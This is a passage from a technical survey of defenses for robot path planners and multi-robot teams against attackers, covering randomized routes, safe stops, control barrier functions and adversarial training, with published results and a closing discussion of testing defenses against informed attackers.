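If the robot always takes the short route, the attacker can block it and raise the cost of the trip to 20. If the robot chooses each route half the time, the expected cost is (20 + 12) / 2 = 16 when the attacker blocks the short route and (10 + 22) / 2 = 16 when the attacker blocks the long one. No other split has a lower worst-case expected cost. For example, if the robot takes the short route 60 percent of the time, the attacker can raise the expected cost to 16.8 by blocking that route. Knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker, as long as the choice for each trip stays secret.

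But an attacker who sees the chosen route before acting can always block it. The expected cost is then (20 + 22) / 2 = 21, which is worse than always taking the short route. Malicious software on the robot could do this, as could a person who waits to see which corridor the robot enters.

Random choice also lengthens the average route from 10 to 11 when nobody attacks. If an attacker who can't see the choice blocks a route on a share *a* of trips, the average trip comes to 10 + 10*a* for a robot that always takes the short route and 11 + 5*a* for one that chooses at random. Random choice is better only if the attacker blocks a route on more than one trip in five.

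The routes also have to differ enough that an attacker can't block both at a shared point, such as a doorway. RRT's random routes, for example, didn't protect the robot arm from five well-placed cubes in Tang and colleagues' tests.

### A deadline and a safe stop

An attack that slows a planner is most dangerous if the robot keeps moving without a valid plan. One defense is to end every plan with a stop inside an area the robot has already checked. If the next plan isn't ready by a deadline, the robot makes that stop.

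A robot that brakes when its planner misses a deadline needs free space ahead. With a deadline of 50 milliseconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 55 centimetres to stop, including the 5 centimetres it travels before braking. At 2 metres per second it needs 2.1 metres. In crowded surroundings, the robot therefore has to drive slowly even when nobody is attacking it.

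A safe stop turns a possible crash into a delay, which may be all the attacker wants. Stopping may also fail against a moving obstacle that keeps coming. Vemprala and Kapoor's simulated target couldn't stop, so their crash rates, including those with a heavier collision weight, don't show how well this defense would work.

### Robot teams with an adversary among them

A control barrier function measures how far a robot is from an unsafe state, with zero as the limit. The controller lets the robot carry out its task but adjusts any command that would make this measure fall too quickly. A simple rule is that the measure may fall by no more than its current value per second. A robot that is 50 centimetres from its minimum clearance can approach at up to 50 centimetres per second, but at 10 centimetres it has to slow to 10 centimetres per second.

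*Multi-Robot Adversarial Resilience using Control Barrier Functions* (Cavorsi, Capelli et al., 2022) uses the method to protect a team from a member that sends false information. The robots have to agree on a direction of travel. Each robot discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it, where F is the largest number of adversaries it has to tolerate. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

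Suppose F is 1 and a robot with a heading of 10 degrees receives headings of 0, 5, 20 and 90 degrees. It discards 0 and 90, then averages 5, 20 and its own 10 to get about 12 degrees.

This filter works only if the robots have enough links to still hear from honest neighbours after discarding values. Checking that condition exactly is NP-hard, so Cavorsi and colleagues instead use algebraic connectivity, which rises as the links between robots grow in number and strength. Keeping it above 4F is enough to tolerate F adversaries. In their system it can't exceed the number of robots, so a team of six can tolerate one adversary and a team of ten can tolerate two.

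In 20 runs with small wheeled robots, one robot held its own heading regardless of the others. The barrier function kept the team's connectivity above the required level, and the robots avoided obstacles and one another. In a comparison run, a controller that only kept the team connected let two robots drift too far away, and their headings never matched the others'.

Staying close together is difficult around obstacles. In one simulation, ten robots with a radio range of 2 metres had to tolerate two adversaries. They could split up around an obstacle only if it was at most 54 centimetres wide. If it was wider, some robots had to turn back, and the team could get stuck. In a narrow corridor, the robots have to form a line, which doesn't have enough links. Cavorsi and colleagues therefore offer a version of their method that lets connectivity drop temporarily. Six robots got through a corridor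 this way, but for part of the trip they weren't guaranteed to tolerate an adversary.

*Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) notes that controlling algebraic connectivity can force a team to maintain unnecessary links, and proposes a barrier function that controls the team's resilience more directly. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) provides guarantees for a related method in controllers that use measurements taken at intervals. Such guarantees can depend on strong assumptions. *Beyond Robustness*, a 2021 review of resilient robot teams, describes an earlier guarantee that requires the honest robots to know which robots are adversaries, whereas Cavorsi and colleagues' method requires only a limit on the number of adversaries.

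### Adversarial training

Adversarial training can protect learned planners and controllers against altered images and sensor readings. During training, a program searches for small changes to the input that cause the worst errors, and the network learns to respond correctly despite them. This does not protect against a physical obstacle, such as a crate blocking the path.

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured how much adversarial training worsened the performance of a physical robot that follows a person. One network recognized the hand gestures that switched following on and off. With standard training, it classified 98.4 percent of unaltered validation images correctly. Training against changes of up to 1 step on a 255-step colour scale lowered this to 92.8 percent, and training against changes of up to 2 steps lowered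 it to 71.9 percent. Across seven physical scenarios, the standard and 1-step versions each misread 2 gestures, while the 2-step version misread 18.

A second network converted laser readings into movement commands. The team trained it with a method that guarantees the robot won't drive forward in specified situations where an object is less than 20 centimetres ahead. Each higher safety level covers more situations.

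| Training | Validation accuracy | Physical scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The standard network did best, but an altered scan could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The other three networks were guaranteed not to do this, but all of them failed to get around boxes and through a narrow hallway.

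Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested 456 models to see whether larger networks and newer training methods reduce the accuracy lost by making a network more robust. They conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness "by an order of magnitude". In simulated driving, most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs in familiar conditions without leaving the road, but none of those trained against large changes drove safely. In the laser task, no network with a safety guarantee reached the 80 percent accuracy that the robot appeared to need in the earlier physical tests.

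Their gesture results are better than this conclusion suggests. The most robust network, a large vision transformer (a type of image-processing network), correctly classified 88.9 percent of newly collected images and 89.7 percent of validation images under attack. The most accurate network with standard training correctly classified 94.1 percent of the new images, but only 0.8 percent under attack. Losing about 5 percentage points of accuracy on new images may be acceptable where attacks are a serious risk.

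Adversarial training also worked better for Shi and colleagues' walking robot, both in simulation and on hardware. But their attacks didn't alter camera images, so the result doesn't show that the accuracy problem with such images has gone away.

### Can the defenses withstand an attacker who knows about them?

An attacker who knows about a defense can plan around it, so testing a defense only with existing attacks can make it look stronger than it is. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new attack against the improved controller. Lechner and colleagues also attacked each trained network using its own gradients, which requires full knowledge of the network. But they used a fairly fast attack method, and a more thorough one might have found more weaknesses.

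The secure trajectories and the route game allow for an informed attacker in theory, but neither result comes from a physical test. The filter in Cavorsi and colleagues' system also has a theoretical guarantee against any false values from up to F adversaries. In the physical runs, though, the adversary kept sending the same heading and moved with the team. A better-informed adversary might move away to weaken the network, or wait until the team entered a narrow corridor.

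No one appears to have tested message authentication, map clearing, random routes or a safe stop against an obstacle attack designed to get around them. An attacker could get around clearing by putting the false obstacle in the stored floor plan, choosing a position that the robot's laser won't reach, or adding the obstacle again each time the robot clears it. An experimenter could test this in Szvoren and colleagues' warehouse simulation by first repeating the original attack with clearing switched on, then limiting the brute-force search to positions where clearing doesn't work. The difference in delay between the two attacks would show how much protection remains once the attacker knows about the defense.
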